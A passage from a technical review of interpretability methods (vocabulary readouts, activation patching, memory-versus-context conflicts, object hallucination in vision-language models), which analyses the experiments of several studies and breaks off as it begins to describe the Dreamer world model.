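Here $t'$ ranges over position $t$ and every later position, $W$ is the output layer, and "norm" rescales the vector. The J-lens ranks the words that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The logit lens is the same formula without $J_L$. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction, called its J-lens vector, which an investigator can add or remove.

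A readout trained to predict the model's output is less suitable, because it can skip the content the model is holding. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with one such readout, the tuned lens, on a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken step "Mars". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth), while the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

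The third method uses features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This can reveal concepts nobody thought to test for, but the training takes a lot of compute and the interpretations can be wrong.

With any of these methods, an instruction such as "imagine a dog" may change the activations in ways that have nothing to do with dogs. An investigator therefore needs to measure the signal for an unrelated concept, such as a zebra, in the same run as a control. It also helps to measure the dog signal in a run without the instruction, since some concepts may score high regardless of the prompt.

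### Telling a model what to think about

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured the cosine similarity between the word's concept direction and the activations at each token of the sentence. He used other unrelated words as the baseline.

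In every model, the signal was above baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and weaker when it was told not to. In most models, even the weaker signal was above baseline. The signal tended to spike at a few tokens with no obvious pattern, so measuring at only one position could easily miss it.

The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed toward the end. In Claude Opus 4.1 the signal returned to baseline by the final layer, but in the Claude 3 models it did not. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so Lindsey suggests that the older models were representing something closer to an impulse to say the word. The older and less capable models also tended to have larger gaps, so gap size is not a good measure of how well a model can control what it represents.

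Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly instructing it to. When sentences used the same words without an instruction or incentive, as in "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", the gap was much smaller or absent, so positive and negative wording alone does not explain the main result. But both sentences mention aquariums, so this control does not show how much of the signal comes from the mention itself.

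Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a visual version as a brief additional test. They showed the model a picture of one object, $Y$, and either told it to imagine another object, $X$, told it not to think about $X$, or gave it neither instruction. The model produced the same sentence, "This is a photo of a $Y$", in all three conditions, so its wording could not explain differences in its activations.

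| Direction measured | Layers | Concepts for which "imagine" exceeded "do not think" |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, estimated from text | 37–61 | 95–99% |
| $X$, estimated from pictures | 37–53 | 85–93% |
| An unrelated concept | Those in the comparisons above | 35–59% |

These percentages show how consistent the difference was across 150 concepts, not how large it was. The control fell as low as 35%, which would be very unlikely if each concept were an independent coin toss, so the two instructions may also have moved the activations relative to unrelated concepts. The measured control is therefore a better baseline than the 50% expected by chance.

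Directions estimated from pictures could be responding to the same abstract content as text directions, so the result for them does not show that the model formed an image of $X$. The two kinds of direction become more alike with depth. At layer 37, a picture direction's nearest text direction stood for the same concept in 33% of cases, and at layer 53 in 67%. To check, an investigator could remove the part of each picture direction that lies along the text direction and see whether the remainder still responds to "imagine".

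### When the instruction names the concept

The main weakness of both experiments is that the instruction contains the word. Attention can carry "aquariums" from the instruction to the sentence the model is writing, so the signal may be memory for a word in the context. In that case the representation is perception-like, even though the word is absent from the sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much a mention contributes. They gave the model something to hold in mind while it copied an unrelated sentence, then counted the trials in which the target topped the J-lens ranking at any layer and position. Without any mention the rate was about zero. They compared four kinds of prompt:

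- *Focus* told the model to concentrate on the target.
- *Mention* named the target without an instruction.
- *Don't think* forbade the model to think about it.
- *Ignore* described the target as irrelevant to the task.

When the target was a member of a category or a piece of arithmetic, a mention alone put it at the top in most trials, and *focus* added only a little. The rate for *don't think* was about the same as for *mention*, while the rate for *ignore* was well below it in every model. A mention could account for most of the signal in the earlier experiments, including the signal that remained when Lindsey told models not to think about the word. This need not conflict with the 95–99% in the visual experiment, because a small difference can have the same sign for almost every concept. The counting rule may also hide some of the effect of *focus*, because it counts a trial in which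 the target came top once the same as one in which it stayed there throughout.

The *ignore* result shows that a model's instructions affect how strongly it represents a word it has read. To show that the model also recalls something, an investigator has to look for content the instruction doesn't mention. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same place went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

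The instruction contained neither "orange" nor "seven", so both must have come from the weights or the model's own computation. "Orange" is therefore recall-like even if it came up by simple association with "citrus" and not because the model followed the instruction to concentrate. Only a comparison with a prompt that just mentions citrus fruits could show that the instruction caused it.

A question can also bring up content inside a model without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech the next word would be. The model answered both correctly. "Adjective" or "adj" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage when the model was asked for the part of speech, and at none when it was asked for the word itself. Since the passage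 was the same, the difference came from the question, which did not contain the word "adjective".

### Unspoken steps and planned rhymes

Some tasks require a model to find content that neither the prompt nor the answer contains. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first work out that the animal is a spider. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers.

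The word could still have been a by-product with no role in the answer. To test this, they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_{\text{spider}} \;\; v_{\text{ant}}\,]$$

The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of each J-lens vector in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the operation removes 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Merely damaging the activations would be unlikely to produce that answer.

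Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the answer. If the animal swap had worked because the "spider" vector already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

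In longer calculations, the steps appear in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 appeared first in the readout from Opus 4.5, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the calculation.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's representation the model uses. For each unspoken step, they built a direction without the J-lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step through different clues. They then split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

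| What they swapped, in 90 two-step questions | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of each direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Relying on probes or cosines is risky because most of a direction that reliably indicates a concept may have little influence on the answer. The comparison somewhat favors the J-lens part, because the method selects directions for their average effect on the output. But that effect is on the word itself, and the swaps here changed what the model concluded from the word.

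A model can also represent a planned rhyme before the word appears in its input. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the team replaced this representation with "light", the line ended "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, as expected if the model chooses earlier words to fit a planned ending.

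But the swap applied to every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". Adding "light" at that position could favor "morning" because the two words often go together, even if the model had made no plan at the start of the line. If swapping the words only at the line break still produced "morning light", the plan at the line break must have affected the later words.

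### Content that a readout misses

A model may have information about a concept even when a readout fails to find it. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue passages whose lines were all about equally long. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have had information about their length. But no number words appeared in the J-lens readout, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change the line breaks.

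When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and the J-lens showed number words at 20 positions in one passage. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". The same information can thus take a form that the J-lens detects in one task but not in another. An investigator who finds no trace of a dog should repeat the test with a prompt that requires naming the animal, to learn whether the method could have detected it.

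A concept that appears in the readout does not always affect what the model is doing. For passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the text in Spanish after the swap.

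The J-lens is also limited to one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built substitute directions for about 12,700 common words from activations recorded just before each word, and these recovered longer words much better. In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens returns mostly noise. The team does not know whether those layers lack such content or hold it in a form the method cannot read.

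### Whether these readouts reveal the source

Investigators can tell that the model supplied "spider" only because they know the word isn't in the prompt. The readout would look much the same if it were. The same kind of swap also works on words in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts named in the prompt, such as France and China, in 16 kinds of question on topics such as capitals and languages. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word had been weak in the readout.

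J-lens vectors can change answers both when a concept is named and when the model has to infer it, so the two cases probably share part of their representation. This agrees with the successful transfers in cross-decoding. The swaps showed no sign of a separate marker for source, but they were not designed to find one.

Another observation might lead to such a marker. While the model was copying the sentence about the painting and concentrating on citrus fruits, the readout contained "imagine", "thinking" and "imagery" as well as "orange". A network could use a signal like this to mark content as imagined, but the words might also just echo the instruction to concentrate. They would be better evidence of a marker if they appeared with imagined oranges but not with oranges that the prompt mentioned in passing, and if removing them made the model treat the orange as something it had been shown.

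The second observation comes from prompts that told a model to imagine that its input had a different property, for example that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with real Python and report that the instructions had a larger effect on the part of the activations that the J-lens reads than on the rest. Real and imagined Python might therefore be distinguishable by which parts of the activations change, since only real Python would change both. This might not extend to the spider, however. The JavaScript was still in the input and kept its own representation, while the question about webs contains no other animal to compete with the inferred one.

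### Whether imagined content is a picture

A model can solve a problem that seems to require a mental picture, but its answer may not show how it represents the solution. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) used a task that Finke, Pinker and Farah introduced in 1989. In one item, the participant imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Researchers had thought that people could solve such items only with pictorial imagery.

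McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new items, which were very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, and added 12 of the original items. They gave the instructions to language models as text and to 100 people as audio. The two researchers and other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended result, from 1 to 5.

| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 |
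| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly outscored the human participants. The paper reports the same for o3, but o3's p-value of 0.0067 is above the paper's significance threshold of 0.0028, which is corrected for multiple comparisons.

McCarty and Morales consider three formats that could explain the models' success. The models might use language-like descriptions learned entirely from text, similar descriptions enriched by training on images, or something like pictures. They favor a language-based explanation, partly because more reasoning helped and generated images did not. They also discuss spatial imagery, which represents how an object's parts are arranged without depicting what they look like. Some people who report no visual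 imagery still do well on spatial tasks, and the one such person in the study had the fifth-highest human score.

The scores don't show which of these formats the model uses. Longer reasoning could help a model describe each shape in words, or give it more steps to update a spatial layout. Poor results with generated images might only mean that the image generator drew the shapes badly, as the paper acknowledges. Also, when a model writes out its reasoning, that content becomes input, so the model has less to hold in its activations. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the strongest J-lens content harmed mathematical problem solving much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

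Activations could provide better evidence, but a vocabulary readout would not be enough, because it would return "umbrella" whether the model had drawn a picture, recorded a layout or combined verbal descriptions. A more informative test would stop the model after the rotation, before it has written anything about the shape, and apply a decoder trained on pictures. If the decoder could tell a rotated D from a rotated B and recover details such as which side was curved, that would be evidence that the model holds the shape in a format with spatial detail. Changing the decoded orientation should then change the final answer.

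Latent visual tokens offer a more specific place to look. These are vectors that some multimodal models generate between words, in place of text, to serve as inner images. Calling them visual does not establish what they contain. If training rewarded the vectors for resembling the features of a helpful picture, their resemblance to such features shows that the training worked, but not that the model uses them. An investigator has to test content and use separately:

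- To test for visual content, train a decoder on real image tokens and apply it to the latent ones, using items that share a verbal description but differ in appearance.
- To test whether answers depend on that content, replace the latent tokens with those from another problem, keeping the text the same. If they carry the solution, the answer should move toward the other problem's answer.
- To find out whether the tokens merely give the model more steps in which to compute, replace them with the same number of uninformative vectors. If accuracy stays the same, the model did not need their visual content.

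## Patching activations to separate recall from reading the input

Replacing one problem's latent tokens with those from another is a form of activation patching. Researchers can replace any activation in a network this way to test whether that activation carries particular information to the answer.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose an investigator asks a vision-language model "Is there a dog?" and measures the logit difference, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" before it converts scores into probabilities.

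1. **Clean run.** The model receives a photograph of a dog, and the investigator saves its activations. The logit difference is 4, so "yes" is about 55 times as likely as "no".
2. **Contrasting run.** The model receives the same question with a photograph of a car. The difference is −2, so "no" is about seven times as likely as "yes".
3. **Patched run.** The investigator repeats the contrasting run but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the altered state. The difference is now 2.5.

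The normalized effect compares the change caused by the patch with the change caused by the photograph:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{contrast}}{\text{clean} - \text{contrast}} = \frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.75$$

This one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a negative effect means it moved the output further from the clean run. The effect becomes unstable when the clean and contrast runs nearly agree. With logit differences of 0.2 (clean), 0.1 (contrast) and 0.5 (patched), the effect is 4, although the patch barely changed the answer.

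The patch can cover a whole residual-stream vector or a smaller component, such as one attention head or the MLP, the block that processes each position separately. Some patches succeed trivially. Overwriting the last position after the last layer always gives an effect of 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Overwriting every image token before the first layer also gives 1, because this is equivalent to showing the model the dog. Patches between these extremes are informative because they show at which layer the effect moves from the image tokens to the last position.

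An investigator can also reverse the test by inserting an activation from the contrasting run into the clean one. The two directions can give different results. If two heads carry the same information about the dog, restoring either one's clean activation may bring back "yes", while replacing either one's may change nothing.

### Noise or a matched input

The contrasting run can use noise instead of a second photograph. This is easy to apply to thousands of questions because it needs no matching picture. But noise removes the lawn and the lighting along with the dog, and may leave the model with nothing it can interpret as a photograph. A large effect could come from restoring any of these.

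*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) used matched prompts, which differ in one thing and are otherwise the same, to study text that contradicts what a model has learned. Each prompt contains a false statement (such as "The capital of France is London"), an instruction to use or ignore that statement, and a question.

| What differs | Clean run | Contrasting run | What a patch can locate |
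|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Ignore the statement (Paris) | Use the statement (London) | The choice between memory and context |
| The question | Ignore the statement; capital of France? (Paris) | Ignore the statement; capital of Italy? (Rome) | The recalled answer |
| The statement | Use the statement, which names London (London) | Use the statement, which names Rome (Rome) | The copied answer |

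Patching between matched runs cannot detect components that do the same thing in both. In the second row, patching a component that recognizes questions about capitals would have no effect, even if the model could not recall anything without it.

### Why an effect can mislead

A component can be important even if patching it has only a small effect, because another component may carry the same information or start to compensate once the first is removed. Patching several components together can reveal such backups.

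A large effect can mislead too, because patching creates states that no ordinary input would produce. After the patch in the example, one activation reflects a dog while the others still reflect a car. Setting a component to zero can take the network even further from normal operation, and its answer may change only because it has stopped working properly. Altering the same number of randomly chosen components is a useful control.

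The effect of changing several components together also differs from the sum of their separate effects. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b passages that argued for a false capital, then tried to restore the true one by setting attention heads to zero. They ranked the heads by how much removing each one alone helped.

| Heads removed | Probability of the true capital |
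|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten helpful heads worked less well than removing three. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early layer alters the input to later heads, which then behave differently. Their method, JuICE, avoids some of this interference by running the model twice. It saves the outputs of selected heads in a normal run, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run.

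### Text that contradicts a stored fact

Text that contradicts what a model has learned is useful because the model's answer shows which source it used. After the statement "The capital of Poland is London", the answer "London" comes from the input (perception-like) and "Warsaw" comes from the weights (recall-like).

Early work on recall used prompts with no conflict. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the name of a prompt's subject and then restores activations one at a time. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarizes what this and later studies found. Information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name. Attention carries the relation, such as "capital of", to the position just before the answer, and then retrieves the answer from earlier positions.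 More recent work has found several such mechanisms whose contributions add together.

Attention is therefore involved in both recall, where a head reading from the position of "Poland" can output "Warsaw", and copying, where a head reading from the position of "London" can output "London".

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads that favored either the memorized city or the one in the context. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and compared its scores for the two cities, rather than patching activations. They selected one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made the model give the city from the context in 88% of cases and the memorized one in 4%.

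A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution, so the altered head makes "Warsaw" less likely. The result shows that reversing this one head can override the rest of the network, but not that the head normally determines the answer. Yu and colleagues also found that the head specifically promotes geographic information, so it may be specialized for geography rather than for recall in general.

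*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) located memory heads and context heads in later layers with path patching, which alters only the connections between chosen components. Pruning the memory heads made models rely more on the context, and pruning the context heads had the opposite effect. The paper acknowledges that these heads may also have other functions.

### A direction that selects the source

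Minder and colleagues tried to locate the model's choice between recall and the input. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow instructions to use or ignore a false statement, then patched the attention outputs at the last position of the prompt.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from the recalled one to the context's, or the reverse. But when the switch was toward the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the choice between recall and context, and later layers seem to supply the answer. Recalled and copied answers entered at partly different layers, but patching in either one required layer 24.

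The team then trained a direction $u$, of length one, so that exchanging its value between two matched runs after layer 16 also exchanged their answers. To use it as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value themselves:

$$\tilde{h} = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $c = 6$ selects the context and $c = -6$ selects memory. If an activation's value along $u$ is 4, choosing memory subtracts 10 units of $u$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

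With this "knob", the fine-tuned model answered correctly under both settings for 83% of the test items, compared with 95% with written instructions. The team had trained $u$ to change answers, so its success in that model partly reflects that training. But the same direction reached 73% in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not fine-tuned on the task, so the model probably already had something like it. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

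The direction that selects a source acts before the answer appears, so it could work in a network that keeps no record of where the answer came from. It therefore may not label content that has already arrived. To look for such a label, an investigator could give the model text that conflicts with its memory, without instructing it which source to use. If activations recorded after layer 24 still distinguish copied answers from recalled ones when the answer word is the same, the network keeps information about the source after selecting it.

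### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues tested whether heads keep the same role when the conflict changes. They compared prompts with no false statement, with one false sentence, and with a coherent passage supporting the falsehood. For the prompts with one false sentence, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer.

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect with the coherent passage. Removing one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", which is confusing because removing a head that supports the context's answer should make that answer less likely.

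Whole components were no more consistent. Removing the attention step favored the memorized answer for all three kinds of prompt in only six of Gemma's 26 layers. Removing the MLP did so in one layer, and removing both did so in none. A head that looks like a recall component in one set of prompts may therefore be responding to something specific to those prompts.

### Whether copying is easier to induce than recall

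Yu and colleagues found it harder to make a model recall than copy. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied this asymmetry in three models with one or two billion parameters. They averaged activations for contexts that mentioned a false answer in an irrelevant sentence, then subtracted the average for contexts that stated it as fact. The resulting vector should favor recall when added and copying when subtracted.

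Subtracting three times the vector at the subject, the false answer or the last token was enough to induce copying. Restoring recall took 30 times the vector, worked only at the false answer's position, and made the output less fluent. At 100 times the vector, the text became incoherent, but scores for the intended answer were often still high, so those scores alone can't show that the intervention worked.

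Inducing copying took a weaker push and worked in more places than restoring recall, but it did not succeed more often. On one benchmark, the best results in the three models were 66%, 74% and 25% for restoring recall, and 34%, 46% and 15% for inducing copying. The prompt told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made recall harder to restore. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction could have affected their results.

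The successful recall intervention also reduced attention to the false answer. It may have worked by keeping "London" from reaching the rest of the network, so that nothing competed with "Warsaw". That would explain why it had to act at one position, but we would learn little from it about how recall works. Minder and colleagues' knob needed settings of equal size for the two sources, so the asymmetry may depend on where in the process researchers intervene.

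### What tips the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models and varied the prompts. Several factors had large effects:

| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models tended to recall more (rank correlation of 0.48 for capitals) |
| How often the country is mentioned in ordinary text | Recall clearly rose with frequency in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B |
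| Training after the main training stage | Recall of capitals rose by 41 points in Ministral-3 Instruct and fell by 10 in Qwen3 |
| Wording of the question | Recall changed by up to 95 points in the same model |
| A coherent passage supporting the false answer | The probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19 |
| Unrelated text before the question | Copying rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by up to 39 points in other families |

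Wording had its largest effect on Qwen3-14B, when the team replaced the question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". An effect this large makes it risky to conclude from one prompt that a model is inclined toward memory or context.

The unrelated text was about plant cells and did not support the false capital. Li and colleagues' coherent passages differed from their single sentences in both length and persuasiveness, so length could explain some of the changes in the heads' roles. Repeating the patching with an unrelated passage of the same length would show how much.

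Fouilhé and colleagues also tested what the models knew before adding any conflicting context. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When such a model repeats a false author from the context, it has no recalled answer for the context to override. Patching studies of recall should therefore include only facts that the model can produce without help.

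### Whether recall and copying have separate components

The evidence supports the view that recall and reading from the input involve some separate steps, but not that they are two separate systems. Unlike copying "London" from the prompt, retrieving "Warsaw" requires an association stored in the weights. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues found that the two answers enter at partly different layers. But both answers depended on layer 24, and Li and colleagues found that a head's role can reverse with the prompt.

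*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a more detailed example from GPT-2 small. Two attention heads move a country's name to the answer position. The weights of one head can map some countries to their capitals. The other head's weights can't do this, and that head is also active in tasks that a model can solve from the prompt alone. At least one component is therefore used for both recall and reading, so later layers can receive both kinds of answer through it. This is evidence against the idea that a network marks the source of content only by location.

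Separating recall from reasoning is different from separating recall from reading the input, because a model can reason about facts in its prompt or facts it recalls, as when it works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that disabling "recall circuits" lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by only 2%, while disabling "reasoning circuits" lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%.

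These results came from 60 questions, 30 of each type, so each of the larger drops is a difference of only four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues conclude that deeper layers support reasoning, although the layers that consistently specialized in it were 1, 2 and 18 of the model's 28 layers.

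Another problem is that the reasoning tasks supplied the relevant facts, while the recall questions did not. One type of reasoning task gave sentences in Chickasaw with English translations and asked for new translations. Another stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Any difference in the activations could therefore reflect reading from the prompt as well as reasoning. Separating the two would require both reasoning tasks that depend on recalled facts and simple questions whose answers are in the prompt.

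### Two proposed pathways for object hallucination

Images can also conflict with a model's stored associations, as when it reports a kettle that isn't in a photograph of a kitchen. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to look for the components involved in such errors. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B.

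The questions came from POPE-adversarial, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. The absent objects it asks about often occur with the objects shown. For each question, Liu and colleagues ran the model normally, then ran it again with noise added to all the image tokens. They restored one attention or MLP component at a time and measured the normalized effect on the difference between the correct and incorrect answers.

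They then compared questions where the model correctly said "no" with questions where it wrongly said "yes". Components with a clearly larger effect on the correct answers formed the "visual grounding pathway", and those with a clearly larger effect on the errors formed the "hallucination pathway". Each model had 26 to 48 such components. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, while hallucination components were concentrated in early layers and near the ends of the network.

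One result supports the method. In Llama-3.2-Vision, image information enters through eight special attention layers, and the strongest grounding component was one of them.

Two of the study's other findings are weaker. Liu and colleagues report that restoring grounding components favored the right answer when the model had been correct but the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. Restoring any component that carries information from the clean run should have this effect, since the clean run's answer was wrong when the model hallucinated. They interpret the reversal to mean that these components had come to follow the model's non-visual output. But the question was the same in both runs and only the image tokens differed, so an answer based on the text alone would not have changed. The reversal suggests instead that the picture contributed to the error, perhaps because the kitchen made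 the model more likely to report a kettle. The noise may also simply have made the model more likely to say "no".

They also conclude that the components in each pathway are redundant, because restoring them together had on average only 32% of the effect expected from their separate effects. But they calculated the expected effect by adding the sizes of the separate effects and ignoring their signs. By this method, effects of +1 and −0.5 give an expected total of 1.5, even though two components that don't duplicate each other would have a combined effect of 0.5. Many effects in each pathway had opposite signs, so the low figure does not establish redundancy.

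### Recalled objects or a bias toward "yes"

To test the hallucination pathway, Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA they weakened only the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. False "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. As a control, they weakened the same number of random components in three of the models, which slightly increased false "yes" answers on average.

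These results don't show whether the pathway carries a representation of the absent object or merely makes the model more willing to say "yes". The comparison the team used to find the pathway doesn't show this either, because every error in it was a "yes" and every correct answer was a "no".

The accuracy figures offer a check because, together with the rate of false "yes" answers, they determine the rate of correct ones if half the questions are about objects that are present, as in the samples with full counts. The table also gives $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the rate of correct "yes" answers, $F$ is the rate of false ones, and $z$ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. $d'$ is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two cases apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer.

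| Model | False "yes" | Correct "yes" | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.5% | 2.4 → 2.4 |

Every model gave fewer correct "yes" answers as well as fewer false ones. Llama-3.2, which had the 76% reduction, began to miss about a quarter of the objects that were present. The models' ability to tell present objects from absent ones hardly changed. Llama's $d'$ rose slightly, so the intervention may have done more than shift its bias, but the rise is close to what sampling error could produce.

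Liu and colleagues say that the Llama-3.2 figures come from 400 questions kept separate from the 100 used to choose the multiplier. However, no number of correct answers out of 400 gives the reported accuracy of 84.6%, whereas 423 out of 500 gives exactly that. The evaluation may therefore have included the 100 selection questions, though this probably had little effect because there were only four multipliers to choose from.

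Liu and colleagues recognize the same bias toward "no" in a competing method. When they steered InternVL3-8B strongly along directions found by probes, false "yes" answers fell to 6%, but correct "yes" answers also fell, from 94% to 78% of the objects present. They rejected that setting as an overcorrection, but the table implies almost the same result for their own intervention on this model.

The researchers reject the idea that both pathways reflect a shared bias toward "yes", because completely removing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance and affected the models differently. Four always answered "no", and InternVL3-8B appeared to guess. This shows that the models need the grounding components, but not what the hallucination components do. The comparison is also uneven, since the researchers removed the grounding pathway completely but only weakened the hallucination pathway.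 When they halved the grounding components' outputs instead, accuracy barely changed in any model, and in InternVL3-14B false "yes" answers fell from 20% to 8% on the 100 selection questions.

The intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the models. Every correct answer in that test was "no", so a bias toward "no" would also have reduced these errors. Errors about attributes such as color changed little in three models, which is some evidence against a uniform bias. However, a small bias toward "no" might not change answers about attributes if the models are very confident in them.

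The best current explanation is that suppressing the pathway mainly makes the models less willing to say "yes". It may also weaken a representation of the absent object, but the experiments do not isolate one. Three further tests could do so:

- Ask "Is the kettle missing from this picture?", so that a hallucinating model says "no". If the pathway carries the kettle, weakening it should make these "no" answers rarer. If it carries a bias toward "yes", weakening it should make them more common.
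- Leave the network alone and raise the score that "yes" needs to win until false "yes" answers fall by the same amount. If the model then misses more of the objects that are present than it does with the pathway suppressed, the pathway does more than set a bias.
- Take two kitchen photographs, one in which the model wrongly reports a kettle and one in which it wrongly reports a toaster, and patch the pathway's activations from the first run into the second while asking the model to list what it sees. If they carry recalled content, "kettle" should replace "toaster".

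## Comparing observed and predicted states in world models

When a vision-language model reports a kettle in a photograph, an investigator has to infer whether the report came from the image or from the model's weights. World models, which predict how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions, largely avoid this problem. A world model can update its internal state from each new observation or, when there are no observations, from its own predictions. The software determines which happens at each step, so the investigator knows which states had a current input.

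### How Dreamer produces both kinds of state

Dreamer is an agent that learns to act by practicing inside its own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. At each time step $t$, the model computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

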